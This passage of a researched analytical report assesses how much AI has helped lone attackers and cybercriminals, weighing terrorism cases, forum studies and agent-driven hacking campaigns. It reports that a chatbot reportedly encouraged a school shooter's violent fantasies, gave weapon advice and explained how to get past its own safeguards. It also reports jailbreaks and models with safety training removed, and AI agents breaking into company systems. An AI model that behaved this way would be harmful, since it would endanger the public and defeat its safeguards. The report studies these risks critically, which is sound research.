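Mueller describes a 2017 plot in Australia in which the Islamic State supplied materials as well as advice. An adviser in Syria instructed several brothers, and the group sent them explosives and parts from Turkey. Australian police said that the brothers had built a working device, although they had taken it apart before police could examine it. The brothers still abandoned their attempt to get a bomb onto an airliner, and Lebanese intelligence had been monitoring their phones. If the police were right, the brothers, who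 had usable materials, got further than the group in India, but two cases can't establish why.

EU law has restricted sales of some explosive ingredients to the public since 2014, with stricter rules from 2021, and Britain requires private buyers to have a licence for the most sensitive ones. In situational crime prevention terms, these rules increase the effort an attack takes. They also turn shop staff into guardians, like the clerk who reported the American soldier.

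Bomb plots by lone actors are so rare that it is hard to measure how many attacks such rules prevent. The European project found about 17 plots that relied on explosives in 15 years, or between five and six every five years. Even if new rules had no effect, there would be an 18 percent chance of seeing three or fewer in the next five years. The EU's first rules also took effect just as attackers were turning to knives and vehicles, so a fall in bombings afterwards could have had other causes.

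In 2013 an American group, Defense Distributed, published files for a plastic pistol that could be made on a 3D printer. Files like these partly bypass controls on materials, since people with a 3D printer can make gun parts at home. They also differ from a manual because the printer does some of the skilled work.

In 2019 a man in Halle, Germany, attacked a synagogue with homemade guns, some of which had printed parts. He killed two people nearby, but his guns kept jamming and he couldn't get through the synagogue's door. Without homemade guns he might have found another weapon or given up, and we can't tell from one case which is more likely. Lone actors in the EU completed only one attack with a gun in 2025, twelve years after the first files for printing guns appeared, so printed guns have not yet made shootings by lone actors common there.

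### What a conversation could add

Some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has written it down. For example, an experienced cook can tell a beginner why a sauce has split, even if the recipe doesn't explain it. An AI system could supply much of this knowledge, but not the skill that comes from practice. The table applies this distinction to the obstacles that stopped earlier plotters.

| Obstacle | Help from a manual | What a conversational tool could add |
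|---|---|---|
| Instructions that the reader can't follow | The same explanation for everyone | Answers to follow-up questions |
| A failed attempt | Warnings about common mistakes | A diagnosis, if the person can describe what happened |
| Lack of practice | None | Fewer wasted attempts, but no practice |
| Lack of materials | A list | Little, if sellers check buyers |
| Risk of discovery | General advice | No need to ask another person, but the provider may be watching |

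The precedent is least reassuring in the first two rows. Many readers of manuals failed at the points where they needed to ask a question, so the record of manuals probably understates what a good conversational adviser could do. The precedent applies better to the other rows, because someone with a chatbot needs practice, materials and secrecy just as much as someone with a book.

Mumford gives a reason to expect instruction to help some people more than others. In 2015 a senior police officer in Northern Ireland warned that dissident republicans were studying foreign bomb-making methods online to improve their skills. Members of an armed group who have some practical experience can probably use a new technique better than beginners can. A tool that diagnoses mistakes could narrow this gap, which would matter most for lone actors, since they usually have no experienced colleague to ask.

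In the European data, 45 percent of explosives plots became attacks, so even perfect advice could have multiplied the number of such attacks by roughly 2.2 at most. Harm could have risen far more, because most of those attacks killed nobody. The estimate also leaves out people who gave up because the task looked too hard, and good advice might have kept some of them going.

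## What has AI added in the plots where attackers used it?

Researchers have collected more than thirty public cases in which people used AI to prepare an attack. In the attacks by individuals that have enough public detail to judge, most of the help AI gave was available elsewhere, and there is little sign that it made the attacks deadlier. Reporting on a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 and interviews with former members of an armed group in Nigeria are less reassuring.

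### How researchers count AI-assisted plots

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, published *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* in October 2026. The article covers terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 in which AI helped with the operation itself. It excludes people who used AI only to make propaganda. The article mentions "at least eleven" plots and then analyses twelve, so "about a dozen" is a fair reading.

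Tech Against Terrorism, an online watchdog supported by the UN's counter-terrorism directorate, tracks cases of AI acting as an "operational assistant" in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026) summarises the tracker, which has more than 30 public cases involving at least 11 AI tools. Tech Against Terrorism links these cases to more than 70 deaths. The tracker is much longer than ICCT's list partly because it also covers other regions and attacks with no political motive.

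*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) draws on a database of plots and attacks from that year in which people used AI for operational planning. Some used it to learn about weapons or secrecy, some to generate images of the attack they had in mind, and some to refine their tactics in conversation. Other collections cover an even wider range of uses. *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (The Algemeiner, 2025) describes three years of findings by MEMRI, a group that monitors Middle Eastern media. Those findings include posters and music videos as well as attack planning.

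EU governments alone reported 45 completed, foiled or failed terrorist attacks in 2025, while ICCT found about a dozen AI-assisted plots on two continents in nearly two years. AI use may be much more common than this comparison suggests, because police often don't disclose such details. In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that he had used AI, but released little about what he had used it for.

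Broekaert and Webber found a notable rise in AI-assisted plots during 2025. The number would have risen even if AI gave attackers no advantage, because they switch from search engines to chatbots along with everyone else. Suppose 50 people a year plan attacks and look things up online. If 10 percent use a chatbot one year and 60 percent a few years later, AI-assisted plots go from 5 to 30 while the total stays at 50. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, expected AI to turn up more often in investigations for this reason, and warned that analysts would have to separate real innovation from everyday habit.

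### What "linked to" a death means

The figure of more than 70 deaths is easy to misread. If $D_i$ is the number of people who died in attack $i$, the deaths linked to AI are simply $\sum D_i$. The deaths that AI caused are

$$\sum_i \left(D_i - D_i^0\right)$$

where $D_i^0$ is the number who would have died if the attacker had used only other tools. Nobody can observe $D_i^0$. It equals $D_i$ when the AI contributed nothing useful, and it is zero when there would have been no deadly attack without AI. It could even be larger than $D_i$, if bad advice from a chatbot spoiled a plan that would otherwise have worked. So the number of deaths that AI caused could be anywhere from below zero to more than 70.

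MEMRI counts the January 2025 attack in New Orleans, in which a man killed 14 people with a vehicle, as an AI case, though the link to AI is loose. The terrorism researchers Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke discuss the attacker's use of smart glasses, which could have helped him look over the area. But anyone could have walked down the street beforehand, and probably few of the 14 would have lived if he had used an ordinary camera.

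In other cases, AI use is more closely linked to the attack, but there is still little evidence that it made a difference. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda researched bomb-making with ChatGPT before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. Help of that kind could have mattered, but a cell's case is weak evidence of what a lone actor could have done with the same answers.

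### Four attacks by individuals

The table compares four attacks by people acting alone. In every case, the police learned what the attacker had asked the AI system only after the attack, from the system's records or the attacker's own account.

| Attack | Did the person already intend harm? | What help did they seek? | Was it available elsewhere? | Did it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
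| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Apparently | Planning | Yes | No sign that it did |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Probably | A manifesto and preparation | Yes | No sign that it did |
| New York, June 2025 | Probably | Making an explosive device | Probably | Unknown |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | Disputed for June 2025, clear by the attack | Advice on weapons, and company in violent fantasies | The advice, mostly | Unknown |

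A serving American special forces soldier died by suicide in an explosion in Las Vegas and killed nobody else. He had used a chatbot in his planning, but he had more relevant training than almost any other lone attacker, so he had little need for its help. The case would be much more worrying if a beginner had got as far with the same help.

The 16-year-old who stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala used ChatGPT to prepare and to draft his manifesto. He hardly needed technical instruction to use a knife, and lone attackers had been moving to knives well before chatbots. If ChatGPT mattered at all, it may have been by helping him stay committed, because writing a manifesto is partly a way of explaining the attack to oneself.

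The New York case is closest to what people fear, a person with no particular background using AI to make a bomb, but it also has the weakest evidence. After police arrested a man for throwing an explosive device onto subway tracks, he claimed that he had "used AI" to help make it. People under arrest have many reasons to say such things, and his claim doesn't show whether he had tried anything else first.

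Wells concluded in September 2025 that no public case appeared to show AI providing a capability that would have been difficult to get otherwise. That was a fair summary of the first three cases. But AI could still have provided uplift, because some people who could have found the information elsewhere would not have done so. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, accepts in DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) that a determined person will eventually find most information. He thinks AI changes how quickly and easily people without much time or ability can get it. To test this, researchers would need to know how close each attacker had come to giving up, which they can rarely tell from a chat log.

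### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge attacker

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot dead her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five pupils, a teacher's aide and herself at the local secondary school, as The Canadian Press (2026) reported.

Eight months earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI's automated review system flagged extensive ChatGPT conversations in which she described scenarios involving gun violence, according to Mother Jones (2026). A group of employees debated whether to tell the police. Company leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, so they banned the account without telling the police. She then opened a second account, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler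 Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

The police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting (MCAC, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026). Later in February, the company said it had changed its rules and would have sent the shooter's messages to the police under the new ones (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages*, 2026). British Columbia has since announced that it will sue OpenAI for not reporting the shooter.

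OpenAI banned a user who had talked about shooting people but did not report her to anyone. In Eck's scheme, the ban was place management, which protects the service. OpenAI did not alert a handler, such as a relative or a police officer, who could have dealt with her elsewhere. Her second account is a small case of displacement.

A report might not have prevented the attack. Contact with the authorities often fails to stop a lone attacker, as Schuurman and colleagues' cases showed. Like OpenAI's staff, the police would have had to tell a plan from a fantasy. But eight months is a long time, and this is the only one of the four cases in which the record of AI use is known to have given anyone a chance to act.

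The chatbot's contribution is harder to establish. Mother Jones magazine published an account of the conversations in September 2026. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) says that in this account, ChatGPT vividly described the effect of a weapon in a classroom and told the shooter how to get past its own safeguards. But The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) points out that Mother Jones did not disclose its sources.

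A second report followed in November. Owen (2026), in *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'*, writes that it covers conversations about guns. According to Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, ChatGPT advised the shooter on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the attack. Armed with Reason (2026), in *GVPanorama*, a newsletter about gun violence, writes instead that ChatGPT helped her build guns. The difference matters because a gun she could not otherwise get would be a new means of killing, while an accessory for a gun she already had may add little or nothing.

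The most important fact for estimating uplift in this case is therefore whether she used anything in the attack that she could not have had without the chatbot. The coroner's inquest will examine how she acquired the weapons and the role of AI. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that a court has refused to let OpenAI keep the conversations secret, so it may also become possible to check the magazine's account against the logs.

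### Was capability what held attackers back?

Commentators draw opposite conclusions from this record. In *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, Klempner (2026) argues that a lack of capability has limited mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation has, because anyone can want to cause mass harm but planning and carrying it out takes special knowledge. He accepts that the information is often already online, but argues that beginners have lacked someone to tell them why their attempt failed, which a capable chatbot may be able to do.

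Klempner adds a rule about persistence: each time the effort that a plot requires doubles, roughly half of the would-be attackers drop out. If $N_0$ people would persist through an effort of $E_0$, the number who would persist through a larger effort $E$ is

$$N = N_0\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{\log_2(E/E_0)} = N_0\,\frac{E_0}{E}$$

The number of people who persist is therefore inversely proportional to the effort required. If 100 people would put in one month of work, about 12 would put in eight months. An AI system that cut the eight months to four would leave 25, doubling the number of attackers without making anyone more motivated to attack. It is hard to see how anyone could have measured this relationship, since people who drop out early rarely appear in the records.

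The rule also undercuts the contrast Klempner starts from. In his account, people drop out because the work takes more effort than they are willing to put in. Their motivation is therefore a limit too, and technical help works partly by lowering the motivation an attack requires.

Klempner's evidence comes from tests that Alice, the AI safety company where he works, ran in February 2026. Its staff posed as a lone individual seeking help with weapons, using ordinary conversation, and specialists with doctorates in chemistry and biology graded the answers. They counted an answer as a failure if it was both highly unsafe and practical enough to act on. In one session, a model helped with every stage from getting dangerous biological material to using it.

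This is decent evidence that lone actors could get dangerous help. But nobody tried to carry out the advice, and the tests had no comparison group using a search engine, so they did not measure uplift. The questioners were also professionals, who probably recognised a useful answer more easily than a confused teenager would. The historical claim is too broad. Breivik needed only guns to kill most of his victims, and the New Orleans attacker needed only a vehicle. Klempner's argument is much stronger for attacks with unusual weapons, which hardly any lone actor has carried out.

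Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin are sceptical about how much generative AI helps terrorists. They consider what a technology lets its users do, whatever its makers intended, and ask what terrorists can do with generative AI that they could not do before. They conclude that it makes propaganda and research on targets faster and cheaper, but find limited evidence that it significantly improves the ability to attack. They add that a tool can seem more useful than it is, for instance when a chatbot confidently makes something up, and that using one may alert the authorities. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, CSIS similarly expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

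The first three cases in the table fit this view well. But evidence is scarce partly because there has been little research. Glazzard and his co-authors mention a systematic review that found 28 studies of AI and terrorism, only one of which dealt with the benefits of easier access to information, and then only in passing. There are also few plots to study. If AI changed the outcome in none of ICCT's twelve plots, and those plots were a random sample (they aren't), the true share could still be as high as 22 percent, because at that rate there would be about a 5 percent chance of finding no such case among twelve plots ($0.78^{12} \approx 0.05$).

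The distinction between efficiency and capability is also less clear for one person than for an organisation, which can put more people on a slow job. Suppose a plan takes 400 hours of study and a man is prepared to give it 200. A tool that halves the work makes him more efficient, and that gives him a capability he did not have before.

The evidence from past attacks favours the sceptics. Lone attackers have mostly used AI for things that they or others were doing without it. However, nearly all of those attacks used guns, knives or simple devices, where AI could add little capability anyway. They are a poor test of Klempner's main worry, which is attacks that almost nobody could carry out before AI.

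### What former Boko Haram members described

The best evidence against the sceptics comes from north-east Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge interviewed former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram and its rival, Islamic State West Africa Province. According to Ingram's *The handler was the app*, the study used 57 interviews with 27 people and came out in July 2026, two months after Glazzard and his co-authors made their case.

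The former members described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other systems to plan attacks, design explosive devices, repair weapons and keep their operations secret. One of them compared AI to "a human robot" and said they had used it a lot, ADF Magazine reports. Juelich found that the groups had specialised units for AI and trained their members to use it. Much of the help was troubleshooting, which printed manuals could not provide.

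This is probably uplift in the ordinary sense, and it is evidence against the idea that terrorists gain only faster propaganda from AI. The size of the uplift is harder to establish. A former fighter may be right that a weapon worked better after the group consulted a chatbot, but he can't know how well it would have worked if they had asked an experienced colleague instead. People who have left an armed group may also misremember what happened, or tell a researcher the most striking stories. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that Juelich acknowledges the study's limitations and claims uplift only in planning and troubleshooting.

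One of those stories shows why the findings apply poorly to lone actors. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes how one faction used AI to learn a motorcycle stunt from a film. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight succeeded. Ingram writes that the group then captured the base it wanted. An organisation with enough recruits can survive such losses and keep what it learns, but a lone actor who makes one fatal mistake has no colleagues to carry on.

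The groups also had weapons, materials, experienced members and places where they could practise without interruption. A gain in capability helps most where motivation and opportunity are already high, as in an insurgency. A lone actor in Finland or Canada can get the same answers from the same chatbot, but then has to find materials and practise where neighbours might notice. Even in Nigeria, Juelich describes the use of AI as conventional, though some former members said their group had considered mass-casualty weapons.

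### Can a chatbot make someone more willing to attack?

This section has so far considered what AI does for people who already intend harm, but AI might also influence the intention itself. On Christmas Day 2021, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow. He had discussed his plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot called Sarai, which he treated as his girlfriend. A court later convicted him of treason.

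Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the British government, has warned that chatbots could radicalise people, and others cite Chail as the obvious example. An article from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, questions how much evidence there is for this. Chail's case doesn't prove it. He brought a plan to the chatbot, so the chatbot more likely helped him persist than gave him the idea, and nobody can say whether he would have gone to Windsor without it.

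Glazzard and his co-authors doubt that chatbots can turn people into terrorists. They argue that people usually become terrorists through a messy process that involves other people, and that decades of research on mass communication have found audiences stubborn and inattentive. That is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot could talk a contented person into murder. It is less relevant when a chatbot tells someone who already has a grievance that it is justified, because the chatbot doesn't have to overcome any resistance.

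In a DW article, Emily Klein, a researcher at the counter-extremism organisation Moonshot, argues that AI can speed up a person's progress towards violence by validating their grievances and encouraging them in what they already believe, though she does not think there is necessarily evidence that it is creating more terrorists. Rueben Dass, who studies terrorism in Singapore, told DW that some lone attackers now get from ChatGPT the support that Islamic State advisers used to give over messaging apps. He expects more attacks to involve AI, but doesn't expect attacks to become more numerous or more successful as a result.

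If Mother Jones's reporting is accurate, the Tumbler Ridge conversations are the clearest example so far of a chatbot encouraging an attacker. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes the chatbot as telling the shooter, "You can still be twisted." The reports also describe graphic violent fantasies that she and the chatbot developed together over months. These fantasies are not instructions, and she could have written them alone. But a chatbot will continue for as long as the user likes, whereas someone writing alone gets bored or disgusted, and may show the pages to somebody who is alarmed by them.

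Even a tiny effect of this kind could matter, because so many people use chatbots. Suppose 500 million people use them regularly, and each year the encouragement tips one in 100 million of them into an attack they would not otherwise have carried out. That would be five extra attacks a year worldwide, far too few to stand out from normal variation. Some angry people must also have calmed down after talking to a chatbot, and they will never appear in a tracker of AI-assisted plots. The cases therefore can't establish even whether chatbots increase or reduce people's motivation to attack overall.

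Even if a chatbot doesn't encourage attackers, they may confide in it instead of family or friends. In 64 percent of Gill and colleagues' cases, family or friends knew of the attacker's intentions. Klempner cites research in which 53 percent of lone actors were socially isolated, and thinks AI now serves some of these people as a partner or mentor. If half of the attackers who once confided in family or friends confided only in a chatbot, the 64 percent would fall to 32. The chatbot company would still have a record of their remarks, more detailed than any relative could remember, but it might not read it.

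## Why might cybercrime by lone actors respond differently?

A chatbot can advise or encourage someone to commit a physical attack, but that person still has to carry it out. Online, an AI agent (a system that takes a series of actions on its own) can do much of the crime itself. Cybercrime also has plenty of willing offenders and reachable targets, so a lack of skill should hold people back more often than it does in physical violence. The evidence partly supports this prediction. Agents have helped some individuals break into far more organisations than one person could before, but up to mid-2026 AI seems to have given most beginners little help.

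### Routine activity theory online

In routine activity theory, an offender and a target have to meet. Online they meet through a network, so Eck's virus writer never had to come near a victim. A hacker can reach almost any company with a website, whereas a burglar can reach the houses in one town. Phone cloning showed that many people will take up a new method if it pays well and carries little risk.

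Most guardians online are security software and the people who maintain it. Police often don't know who the offender is, and a suspect they identify may live in a country that won't cooperate. In autumn 2026 a security researcher watched a hacker break into companies' websites for about two weeks. Unlike watching a burglar, this wouldn't necessarily show police where to find the offender.

The biggest difference may be that online offenders can try again. The simple model of attacks needs an extra factor to allow for this:

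$$I = M \times c \times n \times s$$

Here $I$ is the number of successful intrusions, $M$ and $c$ are again the number of people with intent and the share of them who are able, $n$ is the number of targets each able person tries, and $s$ is the share of tries that succeed. For a mass shooting or bombing, $n$ is usually one. Online it can be in the hundreds, because an offender loses little when an attempt fails. If better security halves $s$, an offender can make up for it by doubling $n$. Hackers who don't care whom they rob can also avoid good security by finding organisations that lack it.

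Repeated attempts also produce the feedback that Eck described, because a hacker who tries hundreds of targets gives security companies a chance to notice each attempt.

### What criminals could already buy

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, describe how cybercrime came to depend less on skill. In the 1980s a few fairly skilled hackers built their own tools. By the 1990s beginners were using other people's tools without understanding them. Sellers then found it more profitable to run the tools for their customers, a business known as cybercrime-as-a-service. One group might specialise in breaking into computers and another in renting out networks of hijacked machines.

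This market matters because uplift is what AI adds to what people could already do. Suppose 1,000 people want to commit a fraud that needs a program they can't write. They can buy it for $200, and 700 are willing to pay that. An AI system can produce it for $20, and 850 are willing to pay that. All 850 may end up using AI, but it has added only 150 offenders. The other 700 have saved $180 each. Without the market, AI would have added all 850.

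A criminal seller may take the buyer's money and disappear. Hughes and colleagues saw more such scams on cybercrime forums in 2026, many of them involving fake offers of cheap access to Claude, Anthropic's AI system. A reliable tool could therefore be worth more to a beginner than the difference in price suggests.

Besides writing code, a criminal business has to find customers or victims, keep its accounts and servers running, and turn what it steals into money. Hughes and colleagues argue that this dull work limits growth more than coding does. From January 2026, they often saw people announce that they had finished a program with AI's help and then complain that they couldn't make money from it.

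There is no comparable open market for biological weapons, so AI could add more there even if it added little to ordinary cybercrime.

### What forum users gained from AI

Hughes and colleagues studied how criminals were using AI by searching CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They collected 97,895 discussions that mentioned AI and began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. A statistical model sorted the discussions by topic. Two researchers then read about 3,200, some picked at random, some by topic and some by a language model, and one of them read more than 20,000 others.

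About four in five of the language model's picks were relevant, but it almost always misclassified what people were saying about AI. It also tended to pick long discussions of AI-assisted coding, which made that activity look much more common than in the random samples. Collections of striking cases can also make an activity look more common than it is.

People who could already program told each other that AI saved them time, mostly on ordinary software. Beginners got little from it because they didn't know what to ask for and couldn't find the mistakes in what they got back, so a ready-made script was usually more useful. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had learned to hack or built working tools with "Dark AI", chatbots advertised as having no safety limits, despite a lot of excitement about them. The apparent developers of one such product admitted that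 it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. Many newcomers also wanted to learn from other hackers and belong to their community, which a chatbot couldn't offer.

AI made more difference to schemes that were already automated and earned very little per attempt, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. Scammers used it to write messages and generate pictures and voices. They still reported a lot of manual work, and some complained that lonely people were now talking to AI companions instead of to them. Hughes and colleagues conclude that AI has changed social fraud more than hacking, but the forums they studied offered little direct evidence about professional fraud against companies.

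Beginners may have gained so little because the AI systems weren't good enough to make up for their lack of skill, or because the systems' safeguards got in the way. From late 2024, forum users complained that ways around the safeguards were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week, while open-weight models were slower and much less useful. If safeguards were the main reason, a lack of skill was still holding beginners back, and a better open-weight model could change that.

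Hughes and colleagues later added discussions up to July 2026 and read 575 of them. Claude had become a common coding tool on the forums since January, but beginners still complained that they needed expertise to get anything useful out of it.

The study's obvious weakness is that anyone can join these forums, so people with a profitable new method have good reason to keep quiet about it there. Hughes and colleagues reply that a working method would normally have produced a trade in guides and add-ons, and they found hardly any. This argument is reasonable but weaker when the tool is free and easy to use, since little is then left to sell.

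Hughes and colleagues had set out two scenarios beforehand to mark the limits of what might happen. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", a name taken from science fiction, AI agents do the work of a gang, so one person can run a whole criminal service. In "Vibercrime", named after "vibe coding" (writing software by describing it to an AI system), coding assistants lower the barrier to entry, but the criminal economy keeps its existing structure. They found elements of both, in a much duller form, and their main advice to governments and companies was "don't panic". Even in Vibercrime, the milder scenario, many more beginners succeed than they found on the forums.

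### One person doing the work of a team

Some individual cases look much more like the Stand-Alone Complex. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a single criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in a campaign of theft and extortion. In about a month, the campaign affected at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent helped break into networks, sorted the stolen data and wrote ransom notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000. Anthropic concluded that one operator could now achieve the impact of a whole team.

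The extortionist had given the agent written instructions on preferred methods, so they probably weren't a beginner. But Anthropic also found people with few technical skills using Claude to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. One operation sold AI-generated ransomware as a service. So by mid-2025 AI had greatly helped at least a few unskilled people, and some of its output was being sold in the existing market.

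The limits of an unskilled attacker are clearest in AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). In January and February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group used at least two commercial AI services to help them get into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, rated the attackers' own skill as low to medium. They succeeded where the owners had neglected basic security. They mostly failed at anything harder and couldn't adapt when a plan from the AI didn't fit what they found, so they moved on to easier targets. AI let them attack many more devices, but it didn't make them much better at breaking into well-defended ones.

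Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a politically motivated hacker and several profit-seeking individuals running campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. These were the most notable cases Anthropic had found, not typical ones. Suspected affiliates of a criminal collective, ShinyHunters, carried out some of the largest thefts, so they may not count as lone actors.

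Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, describes an October case involving a hacker whom the researcher Snorre Fagerland had been watching. The hacker gave AI agents instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. In about three weeks, the agents tried more than 1,200 websites and broke into those of more than 100 companies, or about 8 percent. Fagerland estimated the cost at $5,000, which is about $50 per success or $4 per attempt.

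A successful break-in typically took the agents around 23 hours. A hundred break-ins would take 2,300 hours, not counting failures, which is more than a year of full-time work for one person. The agents therefore replaced a great deal of labour. They also seem to have supplied skill, because Fagerland, who has nearly three decades of experience, was impressed by some of what they did. How much of that skill the hacker already had is unknown.

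Saving labour also reduces the persistence a crime requires. Someone who would never spend a year breaking into websites might still give an AI a few lines of instructions and wait.

Another case followed in November. According to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026), researchers at the security company Acronis are highly confident that one man in Taiwan used AI agents to target hundreds of organisations in at least 11 countries. The agents stole data from or broke into about ten of them. Commercial AI models mostly refused to help him attack, so he relied almost entirely on models he ran himself, with their safety training removed. He had to copy messages between agents by hand, and a scanning tool once reported a serious security flaw that didn't exist.

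If the man in Taiwan targeted at least 200 organisations, his success rate was 5 percent or less. That is lower than the rate of the October hacker, who used Claude Code and the Chinese model DeepSeek. The refusals may not explain the difference, because the two men's targets were too different for a fair comparison. The October hacker went after online shops, while the man in Taiwan also tried banks and military systems.

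A break-in also doesn't show how much harm was done. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the October hacker took, and one victim, the appliance maker SharkNinja, said the affected site held only product support information. In Taiwan the agents took records of emergency calls, including street-level locations. That is a serious breach of privacy, but stealing records doesn't stop ambulances from reaching people. These cases are good evidence that AI helps individuals steal data, but much weaker evidence that it helps them hurt people.

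### Why the forums and the cases disagree

The forum study found little disruption, but the cases suggest that one person can now do far more damage. Timing may explain part of this difference.

| Evidence | Period covered | AI in use |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime forums, main sample | November 2022 to December 2025 | Chatbots, later coding assistants |
| Lone extortionist | Mid-2025 | Claude Code |
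| Network security devices | January and February 2026 | At least two commercial services |
| Cybercrime forums, later sample | Up to July 2026 | Mostly coding assistants |
| Break-ins at more than 100 companies | September and October 2026 | Claude Code and DeepSeek |
| Hacker in Taiwan | Reported in November 2026 | Mostly models without safety training |

Only the last two cases come from late 2026, and neither is known to have involved the strongest agents then available. Anthropic also found no hacking with its most capable models up to August. The forum study's reassuring result is therefore a poor guide to what a beginner could do with today's agents.

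The evidence from the forums and the cases could also both be accurate for the same period. Suppose 1,000 offenders each break into two websites a year, for a total of 2,000. If ten of them learn to use agents and break into 100 each, the total rises to 2,980, an increase of almost half. Yet 99 percent of the offenders are doing what they did before, and a researcher reading a random sample of their posts would see very little change.

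Some evidence suggests that such people need not talk about their methods. The October hacker used Cairn, a free open-source platform that people can download without buying a guide on a forum. Fagerland found about two dozen copies of it in malicious use.

If AI does replace skill, the most skilled offenders should no longer be so much more dangerous than the rest. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk based on the person's threat profile, how much the AI had contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8 percent of the variation ($0.28^2 \approx 0.08$).

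This fits the idea that skill matters less than it used to, but there is no pre-AI figure for comparison. Guru and colleagues also chose only accounts with enough detail about what the person had done. Beginners who failed probably left less detail, and leaving them out would make skill look less important than it is.

### Has there been more cybercrime?

As with terrorist plots, a growing number of AI-assisted cases doesn't show that crime has increased, so researchers need to count all cybercrime, whether or not it involved AI.

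Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, tried this with about 464 million reports of malicious internet addresses and 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams. They compared roughly the year before ChatGPT's release with the year after it, using the model

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T_t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 P_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the number of reports at time $t$, $T_t$ is the time since the data began, $D_t$ is 0 before the release and 1 after it, $P_t$ is the time since the release, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random error. $\beta_2$ measures any sudden jump in reports, and $\beta_3$ measures any change in the trend. Hughes and colleagues report that the study found an increase.

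That is weak evidence that AI was responsible. The model cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from the effects of other changes at about the same time, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the month ChatGPT came out. The number of reports also depends on how willing people are to report. The data end around late 2023, long before AI agents could break into a company's systems by themselves.

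Anthropic's more recent figures instead measure the share of banned accounts rated medium risk or higher. Among the accounts they studied, Guru and colleagues found that this share rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second. The share could rise even if cybercrime as a whole fell, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. An account could also be rated high-risk without having any known victims.

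If AI is replacing services that criminals used to buy, those services should get cheaper, so falling prices may be a useful early sign. In 2026, many users of the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied said that prices for software work were falling and freelance jobs were becoming scarce. This is consistent with AI replacing those services, although legitimate programmers who had lost work could also have pushed prices down.

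Competition for victims limits how much cheaper tools can increase fraud. If twice as many people send the same kind of scam message, each may earn less, and the public becomes more suspicious. Forum users were already complaining about both. Once almost anyone can run a scam, the main limit on fraud may become opportunity, meaning the number of people who will fall for one.

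## Why have biological attacks by individuals been so rare?

A hacker whose break-in fails can try another website. By contrast, very few people have ever attempted a biological attack, and no one acting alone is known to have caused mass deaths with one. AI uplift could still matter more for biological attacks than for any other kind, because a contagious disease could kill far more people than a gun or a bomb, so even a handful of newly capable attackers could add a great deal of expected harm.

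How much AI adds to the risk depends on why these attacks are rare. Few people may want to cause this kind of harm (motivation). Those who do may lack the laboratory skill (capability), or may be unable to get the materials and work on them unnoticed (opportunity). There is some evidence for each explanation.

### What the catalogues record

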